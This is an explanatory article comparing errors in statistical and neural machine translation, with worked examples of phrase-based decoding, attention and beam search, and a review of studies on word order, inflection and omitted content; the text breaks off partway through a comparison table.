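# Translation errors in neural and statistical machine translation, and the problem of missing content

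## How do statistical and neural systems translate a sentence, and what errors can they make?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. From the early 1990s until about 2016, most research used statistical machine translation (SMT), which combines several separately estimated models of how phrases translate, how word order changes, and what wording is normal in the target language. Neural machine translation (NMT) then replaced it as the main approach within two or three years. A neural system is a single network that takes the source sentence as input and produces the target sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

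Statistical systems tended to produce scrambled, ungrammatical sentences. Neural systems produce fluent ones, but these can leave out part of the source, and a reader who does not know the source language gets no sign that anything is missing. This error is called omission or, in much of the neural literature, under-translation. Evaluators distinguish adequacy, which is how much of the source meaning a translation conveys, from fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. How each kind of system produces its output explains much of why statistical translations so often lacked fluency and why neural ones can lose adequacy while staying fluent.

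### Phrase-based translation

The main form of SMT is phrase-based translation, which *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) described in close to its standard form. An invented German sentence, *Der Arzt hat die Behandlung gestern nicht abgebrochen*, can show how it works. Word for word, it means "the doctor has the treatment yesterday not stopped", or in normal English, "The doctor did not stop the treatment yesterday."

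The system needs a phrase table before it can translate. The table lists short word sequences in the source language with their possible translations and a probability for each. Developers build it from a large collection of sentences and their human translations. An alignment program first links the words in each sentence pair that seem to translate each other. Koehn and colleagues ran the alignment in both directions, merged the results, and then collected every pair of word sequences whose words link only to each other. The translation probability is a relative frequency, the number of times the two sequences occurred together divided by the number of times one of them occurred.

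A "phrase" in this sense need not be a grammatical unit. German *es gibt* literally means "it gives" and translates as "there is", but neither expression is a grammatical constituent. When Koehn and colleagues restricted the table to grammatical units, they lost more than 80% of the entries and the translations got worse. Phrases don't need to be long either, since a limit of three words already gave top performance. A phrase-based translation is therefore assembled from very short pieces, and the other models have to handle any grammatical relation that spans a longer distance.

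With the table in place, translation runs as follows.

1. The decoder (the program that searches for the best translation) cuts the source sentence into phrases, for instance *Der Arzt* | *hat* | *die Behandlung* | *gestern* | *nicht abgebrochen*. It tries many other cuts as well.
2. It looks up each phrase. For *die Behandlung* the table might offer "the treatment", "the handling" and a dozen rarer options.
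3. It builds the English sentence from left to right. At each step it picks some source words that it has not yet translated, appends an English phrase for them, marks those source words as done (this record is the coverage set) and updates the score. It may take the source phrases out of order.
4. It discards all but the best partial translations at each stage. Koehn and colleagues found that 100 per stage were enough. The output is the best-scoring translation that leaves no source word unmarked.

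The score comes from several models at once. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) lists the usual set: four translation scores for each phrase pair, a language model that gives a probability to any sequence of target words, two reordering models, and penalties that depend on the number of words and phrases. A log-linear model, which Och and Ney proposed in 2002, joins them. In the form that *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with SMT as Posterior Regularization* (2019) gives, the probability of a translation *y* for a source sentence *x* is

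$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{m} \lambda_m h_m(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\sum_{m} \lambda_m h_m(x,y')\right)}$$

Each $h_m$ is the score from one model, normally a logarithm of a probability, and $\lambda_m$ is that model's weight. Developers tune the weights on a separate set of sentences that have good translations. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the decoder can leave it out and pick the candidate with the highest weighted sum.

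The simplest reordering model penalises jumps according to their distance. To put the German sentence into English word order, the decoder has to jump from *hat* over three words to *nicht abgebrochen* and then back over five to *die Behandlung*, for a total distance of eight. Koehn and colleagues used a trigram language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. Every additional word lowers the output's total probability, so the language model favours short output. *Evaluating Indirect Strategies for Chinese-Spanish Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes the word penalty, which despite its name usually works as a bonus, as compensation for this preference.

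With invented scores, the competition between two candidates might look like this:

| Model (weight) | "The doctor has the treatment yesterday not stopped" | "The doctor did not stop the treatment yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (1) | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Reordering (0.3) | 0 | −8 |
| Language model (0.5) | −22 | −14 |
| Number of words (0.3) | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted sum | −12.6 | −12.0 |

The good translation narrowly wins. If tuning had set the reordering weight at 0.5 instead of 0.3, that translation's sum would fall to −13.6, and the version with German word order would score higher. Only the language model favors grammatical sentences, and its contribution to the sum has to outweigh the penalty for reordering words. Because the model scores three words at a time, a sentence can be acceptable in every three-word window and still be ungrammatical as a whole.

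### Neural translation

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) contrasted this collection of small, separately tuned components with one large network that learns the whole task together. In such a network, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder writes the translation from them. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a recurrent network for each part, which processes one word at a time and carries a running state forward. The decoder's only information about the source sentence was the encoder's last state, a vector of fixed size.

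The network defines the probability of a translation as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the translation, and each factor is the probability of the next token, given the source sentence and all the earlier tokens. This is the chain rule of probability, so the factorisation itself involves no approximation. There are also no component models to weigh against each other. Each prediction depends on the whole translation so far, whereas a trigram model uses only the previous two words. A "did" near the start of a sentence can therefore still affect the form of a verb ten words later. Much of the fluency of neural output probably comes from this longer context.

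A single vector of fixed size turned out to be a poor container for long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues gave a model of this type an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, which ended "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The French was right up to the middle of the sentence and then drifted, and its last words meant "based on his state of health". The job and the hospital had gone. Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps one vector $h_j$ for each source position $j$, and for each target word $i$ the decoder receives a fresh weighted average of them:

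$$c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The number $e_{ij}$ measures how well source position $j$ fits the target word the decoder is about to produce. A small network computes it from the decoder's current state and $h_j$, and developers train this network together with the rest of the model. The second formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one for each target word. In one of the paper's examples, the model translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*. The weights jumped ahead to "Area" for *zone* and then moved back one word at a time. The decoder can draw on a distant source word as easily as on the next one, so reordering carries no penalty in itself.

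The network also has to predict where the translation ends. In training, every sentence ends with a special end-of-sentence token, and Sutskever and colleagues explain that this lets the model spread its probability over translations of every possible length. Suppose the decoder has written "The doctor did not stop the treatment". A full stop and then the end-of-sentence token would complete a grammatical English sentence. If "yesterday" gets a lower probability than the full stop, *gestern* may disappear from the translation, whereas a phrase-based decoder would have to continue because *gestern* would still be unmarked in its coverage set.

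Translation systems cannot compare every possible sentence to find the most probable translation, so they use beam search. The decoder keeps a small number *B* of partial translations. At each step, it extends each one with every token in the vocabulary and keeps only the *B* most probable results. When a partial translation receives the end-of-sentence token, the decoder moves it to a list of finished candidates, and the most probable of these becomes the output. The beam can be very narrow. In English-to-French experiments by Sutskever and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks had BLEU scores of 33.0 with *B* = 1, 34.5 with *B* = 2 and 34.8 with *B* = 12. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences an output shares with a human translation. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the decoder can favour short candidates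 when it chooses among the finished ones. This is part of what researchers call length bias.

The Transformer, which replaced recurrent networks from 2017 on, has no running state. *Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang and Zong, 2020) describes how each source position draws on all the others directly through attention, while the decoder still writes one token at a time and ends with a special token. A large language model usually has a single network instead of a separate encoder and decoder. Its developers have trained it to continue text of all kinds, and it translates by continuing a text that begins with an instruction and the source sentence.

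### The kinds of error

The sentence about the doctor can go wrong in four basic ways.

| Faulty translation | Error |
|---|---|
| The doctor did not stop the treatment. | Omission: *gestern* has no counterpart. |
| The doctor did not stop the expensive treatment yesterday. | Addition: nothing in the source corresponds to "expensive". |
| The doctor did not stop the negotiation yesterday. | Mistranslation: *Behandlung* has a counterpart, but with the wrong meaning (that of *Verhandlung*). |
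| The doctor did the treatment yesterday not stop. | Reordering error: the right words in the wrong order. |

Only the last of these looks wrong to someone who reads no German. The others are fluent and fail on adequacy alone. Reordering errors can be fluent too: "The treatment did not stop the doctor yesterday" contains all the right words, in good English, and is false. Annotation schemes differ over where to put the category. The 2018 draft list of error types from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, a group hosted by the web standards body, files word order under grammar and so under fluency. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, treat reordering as an accuracy error and reserve the label for cases where the order changes the meaning. (Accuracy is the MQM word for adequacy.)

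An omission is also different from a word that the system copies over in the source language. A reader of "The doctor did not stop the Behandlung yesterday" can see that a word was not translated and look it up. Both schemes label this error separately, as "untranslated". Phrase-based systems copied a word whenever it was missing from the phrase table. Unfortunately, the neural literature also uses "untranslated" for omitted words. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) defines under-translation as words that are "mistakenly untranslated", and its example is a Chinese verb meaning "be forced to" that is missing from the English output.

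"Under-translation" has two meanings. Tu and colleagues use it for omission. In the W3C list, it means that the target text is less specific than the source, as when a term for one type of military officer becomes "officer". In the running example, "Someone did not stop the treatment yesterday" would be an under-translation in this sense, because *Arzt* is translated only vaguely, as "someone". Thellmann and colleagues follow the W3C usage and treat omission as a separate category. "Over-translation" is also ambiguous. Tu and colleagues use it when the system translates a source word more than once, which is a special case of addition. In the same Chinese example, "close" appears twice. In the W3C list, over-translation means that the target text is too specific.

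The boundaries between error types matter most for negation. "The doctor stopped the treatment yesterday" has no counterpart for the *nicht* in its source, so it fits the W3C definition of an omission, "Content is missing from the translation that is present in the source". But the W3C list illustrates mistranslation with the same kind of error, a warning about a maximum dose that is missing its "not". An annotator who follows that example will label one of the most harmful kinds of missing word as a mistranslation, and so will count too few omissions.

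### Two ways of counting

Researchers who compare systems either count the edits that would repair an output or ask people to mark and label the errors in it.

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines Translation Edit Rate (TER), an edit-counting measure, as the smallest number of edits that turns an output into a reference translation, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the shift of a block of words to another place. Suppose a system writes "The doctor did the negotiation yesterday stop", and the reference is "The doctor did not stop the treatment yesterday". Correcting the output takes three edits: shifting "stop" to follow "did", inserting "not" before it, and substituting "treatment" for "negotiation". The reference has eight words, so the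 TER is 3/8, or 37.5%.

A missing word counts as an insertion, since the person or program repairing the output has to insert it. The insertion rate is therefore an indicator of omission, but a very rough one, because inserting "not" counts the same as inserting "the", and many insertions repair grammar without restoring any content. TER is also calculated without reference to the source sentence. If the reference is an independent translation, harmless differences in wording count as errors. Snover and colleagues give an example of an output that means the same as its reference except for the missing word "American", but has a TER of 31%.

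In human-targeted TER (HTER), people correct the system's own output with as few changes as possible, and the corrected version becomes the reference. For 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems from a 2004 evaluation, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with four independent references to 33.5% with the corrected one. Substitutions fell most, from 25.8 to 14.6 points, presumably because many of them had been synonyms. Insertions fell from 4.6 to 3.5 points. HTER is better for comparing kinds of error, but it depends on the corrector. The four annotators in this experiment knew no Arabic and worked from the English references, so they could restore missing content only where a reference contained it.

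Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme for labelling translation errors. Annotators mark each wrong stretch of text, called an error span, and give it a type and a severity. The W3C list has over 100 error types in a hierarchy, and each project picks the few it needs. Thellmann and colleagues used MQM in 2026 on machine-translated test questions in nine languages, with a professional translator or linguist for each language. Their annotators called an error major if it changed the meaning or could mislead, and minor if the meaning largely survived. They marked additions only on the translation and omissions only on the source sentence, because omitted content leaves nothing in the translation to highlight.

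MQM labels identify missing content much better than edit counts do, but they depend on judgement. Thellmann and colleagues also compared the human spans with those from five automatic annotators. The closest, the language model GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement). They attribute the low agreement partly to different choices about where an error begins and ends, and partly to disagreement about what counts as an error. Only one person annotated each language, so the study did not measure how much two professionals would differ. Omission counts from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the annotators' judgement. Comparing a statistical and a neural system is much more reliable within one study that uses the same annotators and labels for both.

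### The changeover

The studies that make this comparison all come from a short period. In 2014 the network ensemble of Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8 BLEU on English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, dates the decisive demonstration to 2016, when a neural system from the University of Edinburgh ranked first in the news translation task of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign. By about the end of 2016, Google, Bing and Systran were running neural systems online. The Transformer followed in June 2017, and nearly every entry in the 2018 news task used it. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, lists Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Yandex among the companies that had neural systems in production.

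For a few years, researchers had good statistical and neural systems and a reason to compare their errors. One of the first detailed comparisons came out in 2016 and used outputs from a 2015 evaluation; most of the others appeared by 2019. After that, hardly anyone had reason to build a competitive phrase-based system. The direct evidence is therefore seven to ten years old, and most of the neural systems in it are recurrent networks with attention, which the Transformer has since replaced.

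## Which errors did neural systems make less often?

In the comparisons published between 2016 and 2018, neural systems consistently made far fewer word-order mistakes, and fewer mistakes in inflection (the changes of form, such as endings, that mark person, number, case or tense). The results for wrong words were less consistent, and because of how the researchers counted errors, the comparisons contain very little about missing words. Word order and inflection were also the weakest points of the phrase-based design, and both caused errors in German verbs.

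### Why phrase-based systems misplaced and misinflected words

In a German subordinate clause, the verb comes last. The invented clause "that the doctor stopped the expensive new treatment for his youngest patient" becomes *dass der Arzt die teure neue Behandlung für seinen jüngsten Patienten abbrach*, where *abbrach* means "stopped". After *der Arzt*, a phrase-based decoder has to skip "stopped", translate the eight words that follow, and then jump back nine words to translate the verb.

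Many decoders could not make that jump. The number of possible word orders grows factorially with sentence length (eleven words have almost 40 million), so developers set a distortion limit, which is the longest jump the decoder may make. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) used a limit of seven words in the English-to-French phrase-based systems they built for *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. A decoder with that limit cannot produce the correct German order. A single phrase-table entry could not cover the whole stretch from "stopped" to "patient" either, because it has nine words and phrases were also limited to seven.

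Even when a jump is short enough, the reordering model penalises it, and the language model's score has to offset the penalty. The language models of Isabelle and colleagues covered five words at a time. The four words before *abbrach* are *für seinen jüngsten Patienten*, which could be followed by a full stop as easily as by a verb. The language model therefore gives the decoder little basis for choosing the correct sentence over one with the verb in its English position or one with no verb.

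In *Modeling the position and inflection of verbs*, a doctoral thesis on English-to-German translation, Ramm (2018) reports that statistical systems often put the German verb in the wrong place or left it out. Ramm then used a program to rearrange the English sentences into German order, so that "I have read that book" became "I have that book read", and trained a statistical system on the rearranged text. This system no longer had to move verbs long distances. Its output contained more verbs, and more of them were in the right place, which is good evidence that distance had caused much of the problem.

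Inflection errors have a related cause. English "stopped" is *abbrach* if one doctor did it and *abbrachen* if several did, and the phrase table lists both. The decoder chooses an entry for "stopped" almost independently of the one it chose for "the doctor". Only the language model connects the two choices, and *Arzt* is nine words back, well outside its window. The nearest noun, *Patienten*, has the same form as a plural. Ramm's example is "had", which can be *hatte*, *hattest*, *hatten* or *gehabt* depending on the context. Rearranging the English made this problem worse because it moved the English verbs away from their subjects too. Ramm had to add another step, in which a program analysed the grammar of the German output and corrected each verb to match its subject.

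Neural decoders have neither the short window nor the penalty for distance. If the explanation above is right, neural systems should have improved most on word order, especially verb order, and on agreement.

### Six hundred sentences from TED talks

*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared the errors that neural and phrase-based systems made when translating English TED talks into German. The translations came from IWSLT 2015, an evaluation campaign for spoken language translation. The neural system was an ensemble of eight recurrent networks with attention. The three phrase-based systems were a standard one, a hierarchical one (whose phrases can contain gaps for other phrases), and one that combined phrase-based and syntax-based translation.

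The phrase-based systems were strong baselines. Two of them rearranged the English before translating it, much as Ramm did. The training data also differed, which makes the comparison less clean, but the phrase-based systems had more of it. The neural system learned from 120 million words of parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) and no additional German, whereas the combined system had 175 million words of parallel text and another 3.1 billion words of German.

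The test set consisted of 600 sentences, about 10,000 words, from the first halves of twelve talks. Five professional translators corrected the outputs with as few changes as possible. Each corrected an equal share of every system's output, so a strict translator could not put one system at a disadvantage. They had to produce fluent sentences with the same meaning as the English, so they also had to restore missing content.

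| | Neural system | Best phrase-based result |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, per 100 words (HTER) | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Word shifts | 173 | 354 |
| Misplaced verbs | 35 | 116 |
| Inflection errors, per 100 words | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Lexical errors, per 100 words | 18.7 | 22.5 |

Word order improved most. The neural output needed half as many shifts as its best rival's and had 70% fewer misplaced verbs. This is consistent with phrase-based systems having the most difficulty with moving words long distances.

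To count inflection errors, Bentivogli and colleagues calculated the edit rate first on the words as they stood and then on their dictionary forms, leaving out shifts and punctuation both times. If the translator changed the system's *abbrachen* to *abbrach*, this counts as an edit only in the first calculation, so the difference between the two rates measures inflection errors. The neural system's rates were 21.7 and 18.7, a difference of 3.0, and the best phrase-based system's were 27.1 and 22.5, a difference of 4.6.

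The neural system made about 35% fewer inflection errors per 100 words than the system it was compared with (3.0 against 4.6). The study's figure of 19% understates the improvement because it compares the share of each system's edits that were due to inflection (13.7% against 16.9%), and the neural system also needed fewer edits overall.

The edits that remain after this step are lexical errors, and the neural system made 17% fewer of them. This category combines missing, extra and wrong words, because earlier work had found it hard to tell the three apart automatically. If missing words had made up 4 of the phrase-based system's 22.5 lexical errors per 100 words and 5 of the neural system's 18.7, omissions would have risen by a quarter even though lexical errors fell overall. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether omissions rose or fell.

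The length of the output is weak evidence of missing content. The neural translations contained 11,284 words and the phrase-based ones between 11,417 and 11,517, so the neural output was 1% to 2% shorter, or less than half a word per sentence. A few omissions could explain the difference, but so could more concise wording or superfluous words in the phrase-based output.

The neural system was better on all twelve talks. Its lead tended to be larger where the speaker used a more varied vocabulary (a correlation of 0.73, though over only twelve talks). It was also better at every sentence length, but its quality fell faster on the longest sentences. Its score was 15.4% worse on sentences of more than 35 words than on those of 26 to 35 words, while the phrase-based systems' scores were 7.9% worse on average.

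*Neural versus phrase-based MT quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2018) later extended the analysis to English–French, a harder test for neural systems because phrase-based systems usually did very well on that pair. Neural systems again made fewer lexical, inflection and word order errors. Word order improved most for verbs in German and for nouns in French, where the order of noun and adjective often differs from English. However, neural systems made "remarkably more errors" on proper nouns. One likely reason is that phrase-based systems copied unknown words, which for a name is often the correct translation. A neural system has to produce the name, often from pieces of words, and can get it wrong.

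### Nine language directions

TED talks translated into German and French are a narrow sample. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared the best neural and the best phrase-based entries from the 2016 WMT news task. It covered translation to and from English for Czech, German, Romanian and Russian, and from English into Finnish. Its test sets were also larger, with 1,999 to 3,000 sentences each, but it had no corrected versions of the systems' outputs and only one independent human translation per sentence.

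Perplexity, used here to measure fluency, indicates how badly a language model predicts a text (lower is better). It averaged 129 for the neural output and 144 for the phrase-based output. The neural output had lower perplexity in eight of the nine translation directions. The exception was Finnish, where its perplexity was 4% higher.

The language model used to measure fluency was itself a neural network and may have favoured text from a similar network. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena reply that human judges at WMT had also found neural output more fluent, at least for translation into English. That seems a good enough answer for the general result, but the Finnish case suggests that the concern has some merit. The phrase-based team for Finnish had used a similar neural language model to choose among candidate translations, and the neural system's advantage on this measure disappeared.

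To compare word order, they linked the words of each source sentence to the words of its translation and scored how similar the two orders were, with 1 meaning identical. From German into English, phrase-based translations stayed closest to the source order (0.80), followed by neural translations (0.78) and human ones (0.74). Neural systems reordered words more than phrase-based systems did in seven of the nine directions. Their word order was significantly closer to that of the human translation in five directions, while the phrase-based system was closer in one (English to Czech). The other three directions showed no significant difference.

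English to German is an exception, because the phrase-based entry, a hierarchical system with grammatical rules, moved words more than the neural system did. The neural system's word order was still closer to that of the human translation, so its advantage here came from moving the right words.

| Error type | From English, average of five directions | Into English, average of four directions |
|---|---|---|
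| Inflection | 14.6% fewer in neural output | 7.9% fewer |
| Reordering | 12.8% fewer | 11.9% fewer |
| Lexical | 0.6% fewer | 1.4% fewer |

Neural systems made fewer inflection and reordering errors in all nine directions. The average gain in inflection was larger when the target was not English, which makes sense because English has few inflected forms. The gain in reordering was largest for German, at 22% from English and 21% into English, compared with only 6% and 9% for Russian. The TED result for German was therefore real but unusually favourable, and word order errors probably won't halve in other languages.

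Lexical errors hardly changed, and in two directions the neural system made more of them (2% more into Romanian and 5% more from Russian). This looks inconsistent with the 17% reduction on TED talks. The difference in references probably explains part of the discrepancy, since many harmless substitutions can hide a real improvement when the reference is a single independent translation. Many of the 2016 phrase-based systems also contained neural language models, which should have improved their word choice.

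The lexical category again combines missing, extra and wrong words. The program that Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena used counts each separately, but they merged the three because it could not distinguish them reliably. So this study has no usable omission count either. It does confirm, in a stronger form, the neural systems' weakness on long sentences. The phrase-based systems were better on sentences of more than about 40 words.

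### Tests of one difficulty at a time

Counting errors in ordinary text gives little information about rare constructions. Some researchers therefore wrote short sentences that each contained one known difficulty, and checked only whether the system handled it correctly.

Isabelle and colleagues wrote 108 such sentences for English to French. One was "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us". The French verb has to agree with the plural "calls", although the singular "mother" is closer. Three native French speakers answered a yes-no question about each translation, in this case whether the verb agreed with its subject. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations. With two exceptions, every word in the test occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so rare words did not cause the errors.

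The phrase-based system succeeded on 31% of the sentences, and a neural system with the same training data on 53%. Google's neural system, which had far more data, reached 68%. The neural system with the same data gained most on agreement and other matters of word form, where the success rate rose from 16% to 72%. On the three sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the phrase-based system failed every time and both neural systems always succeeded. BLEU scores showed little of this improvement. A second phrase-based system, with additional French text for its language model, scored 36.5 BLEU against 36.9 for the neural system with the same data, but that neural system's success rate on the test was 21 percentage points higher.

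Training data mattered as well as system design. English clauses often end with a preposition, as in "the girl whom he was dancing with", but in French the preposition must go at the start of the clause. The phrase-based system and the smaller neural system failed on all six sentences of this type, while Google's neural system got all six right.

In *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines*, Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017) compared Google Translate's output from February 2016, before it changed to a neural system, with its output from November, after the change. Their German-to-English test had 777 items, and a professional linguist checked every translation that did not match a stored correct version. They also tested several research systems, including an open-source phrase-based system and a basic neural one, both trained on public WMT data.

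| Percentage correct (number of items) | Google, phrase-based | Google, neural | Open-source phrase-based | Basic neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and long-distance dependencies (66) | 12 | 79 | 21 | 36 |
| Function words (19) | 5 | 68 | 11 | 26 |
| Verb tense, aspect and mood (529) | 59 | 80 | 52 | 53 |
| Idioms and other multi-word expressions (42) | 14 | 36 | 21 | 10 |
| Names and terminology (25) | 48 | 48 | 52 | 40 |
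| All categories (777) | 46 | 73 | 43 | 47 |

Google's score rose from 46% to 73%. Verb forms make up more than two thirds of the items, and without them the increase is even larger, from about 18% to about 58%. The examples fit the distance explanation. German *aufhören* means "to stop" and *hören* means "to hear" or "to listen", but in a question the *auf* moves to the end of the sentence. The old system translated the two parts of the verb separately, so *Warum hörte Herr Muschler mit dem Streichen auf?* ("Why did Mr. Muschler stop painting?") became "Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike?" The new system produced "Why did Mr. Muschler stop the strike?", which has the right verb and good grammar but still mistranslates "painting" as "the strike".

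The two systems with public data were only four points apart overall and almost level on verb forms, so much of Google's improvement may have come from the size and refinement of its new system, or from its data, and not from the neural approach alone. A commercial rule-based system, with hand-written grammatical rules, scored 75%, slightly more than Google's neural system, because it was very good at verb forms. Burchardt and colleagues stress that the test does not represent ordinary text. In *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger version, with about 5,500 items for 107 phenomena, on the German–English systems of WMT 2020.

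These tests could miss omissions because both studies counted a translation as correct if it handled the one point being tested, whatever its other errors. A system could leave out a phrase elsewhere in the sentence without penalty. Isabelle and colleagues also deliberately used short sentences, so their results do not reflect the known weakness of neural systems on long ones.

### Where phrase-based systems still did better

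Idioms were the clearest case in which phrase-based systems did better. The German *in den sauren Apfel beißen*, literally "to bite into the sour apple", means "to bite the bullet". Both phrase-based systems that Burchardt and colleagues tested produced the English idiom. All four neural systems translated the words literally, and one wrote "clean apple" instead of "sour apple". A phrase-based system can store a whole idiom with its translation in its phrase table and look it up, provided that the idiom occurred in the training data.

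In the English–French test, the phrase-based system translated three of six common idioms correctly. The neural system trained on the same data translated none correctly, and Google's neural system translated two. Isabelle and colleagues concluded that neural systems seemed short on "raw memorization". The result is only suggestive because the test used so few sentences, and more data evidently helped. In the German test, Google's neural system did better than its predecessor on multi-word expressions overall, but the basic neural system did worse than the open-source phrase-based one.

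Neural systems may also have made no fewer errors with names. In the German test, Google's score for names and terminology stayed at 48%, and the open-source phrase-based system scored highest, at 52%. The test had only 25 items in this category, so the difference is one item, but the result is consistent with the proper-noun errors that Bentivogli and colleagues found in 2018.

Both approaches failed on some other constructions. "John misses Mary" should become *Mary manque à John*, with subject and object exchanged. Every system in the French test kept the English order, which makes Mary the one who misses John. All of them also failed on "swim across", which French expresses as crossing by swimming. Neural systems sometimes applied a rule inconsistently. For example, Google's system correctly translated "I brushed my teeth" and its third-person equivalent but failed on the second-person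 version.

The few findings about missing words do not all agree. Popović compared the problems of the two approaches between German and English in The Prague Bulletin of Mathematical Linguistics (2017). The extended version, *Language-related issues for NMT and PBMT for English–German and English–Serbian* (2018), adds English to Serbian. It lists avoiding verb omissions among the main advantages of neural translation, along with better verb forms and better handling of negation and English noun combinations. This agrees with Ramm's account of German verbs that statistical systems never produced. An example from Burchardt and colleagues shows the same error in translation from German to English. For *Ich habe der Frau das Buch gegeben* ("I have given the woman the book"), Google's phrase-based system wrote "I have the woman of the Book". The output omits "given", but readers would notice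 that the translation is bad.

Another of their sentences went wrong in the opposite way. *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* means "I would not have been allowed to read", and Google's phrase-based system translated it correctly. The open-source phrase-based system had no translation for the last word and copied it, producing "I would not have read gedurft." Two of the neural systems wrote "I wouldn't have read", which is normal English but leaves out the idea of permission.

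## Did neural systems leave out more of the source than statistical ones?

Some comparisons found more omissions in neural output than in statistical output, and others found fewer. In nearly all of them, mistranslation was a more common neural error than omission. Whether missing content is the leading failure of neural translation therefore depends on whether errors are ranked by frequency or by some other measure.

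### Four meanings of "leading failure"

"Leading" can mean most frequent. A neural system would then have to leave words out more often than it mistranslates, misinflects or misplaces them.

The question can also be about omission's share of the errors that remain after the change from statistical to neural systems. Comparing shares between two systems can mislead, because a share also depends on how many other errors each system makes. If a statistical system makes 100 errors in a text, 5 of them omissions, and a neural system makes 40, again with 5 omissions, the share rises from 5% to 12.5% even though the number of omissions is the same. People who read a lot of neural output may come to see omission as its typical error for this reason alone.

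The claim could also mean that omissions became more common in absolute terms when neural systems replaced statistical ones. This version matters most for understanding the systems, because a real increase would have to be explained by how neural systems work.

Omission could also be the most harmful type of error even if it is not common. One missing "not" can do more damage than a dozen mistakes with "a" or "the". Harm is hard to establish from the existing studies because most counted errors without asking anyone how serious they were.

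### Where omissions increased

The most detailed evidence of an increase comes from English-to-Croatian news translation. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) extended their 2017 comparison in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*. They built three systems from the same 4.8 million sentence pairs: a plain phrase-based one, a "factored" phrase-based one and an ensemble of four recurrent networks with attention. The factored system predicts a grammatical description of each Croatian word along with the word itself, which helps it choose the right ending. Two annotators labelled the errors in 100 sentences from each system, using an MQM scheme with extra categories for Slavic grammar.

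| | Plain phrase-based | Factored phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the output | 3,836 | 3,816 | 3,668 |
| Tokens marked for omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Omissions per 1,000 tokens | 9.1 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| Omission's share of erroneous tokens | 3.5% | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Omission's share of the errors tripled between the plain phrase-based system and the neural one, mostly because the neural system made fewer errors of other kinds. The shares imply about 1,000 erroneous tokens in the phrase-based output and about 470 in the neural output. Even with only 35 omissions and the same number of other errors, the neural system's omission share would have been more than double the phrase-based system's, at about 7.7%.

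The increase in the number of omissions is less certain. The statistically significant difference that Klubička and colleagues reported is between the neural system and the factored one. A chi-squared test can check the comparison with the plain system. Together, the two outputs have 84 omission marks on 7,504 tokens, a rate of 1.12%. If both systems had this rate, the neural output should have about 41.1 marks and the phrase-based output about 42.9. The test compares these expected numbers (*E*) with the observed ones (*O*), for marked and unmarked tokens in each system:

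$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{(49-41.1)^2}{41.1} + \frac{(35-42.9)^2}{42.9} + \dots \approx 3.0$$

The terms for unmarked tokens add almost nothing. Two systems with the same omission rate would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The same calculation for the factored system gives a value of about 10.5 and a p-value near 0.001.

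Even these p-values are probably too low. The totals average about 37 tokens per sentence, roughly twice the length of an ordinary Croatian news sentence, so they seem to include every token twice, once for each annotator. The test assumes independent observations, but two annotators' marks on the same missing word are not independent. Halving all the counts gives p-values of about 0.22 for the plain system and 0.02 for the factored one. The annotators also often disagreed about omissions, with a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

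The Croatian neural system therefore very probably left out more than the factored system, but the evidence that it left out more than the plain one is weak. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (Elbayad, Ustaszewski and colleagues, 2020) summarises the study as concluding that neural translation tends to sacrifice completeness for fluency. The comparison with the plain system does not support so strong a claim.

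*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim and colleagues, 2016) found a larger increase in a smaller sample. It analysed 50 sentences translated from English to French by the translation company SYSTRAN's new neural system and Google's statistical system.

| Errors in 50 sentences | Google, statistical | SYSTRAN, neural |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 4 | 13 |
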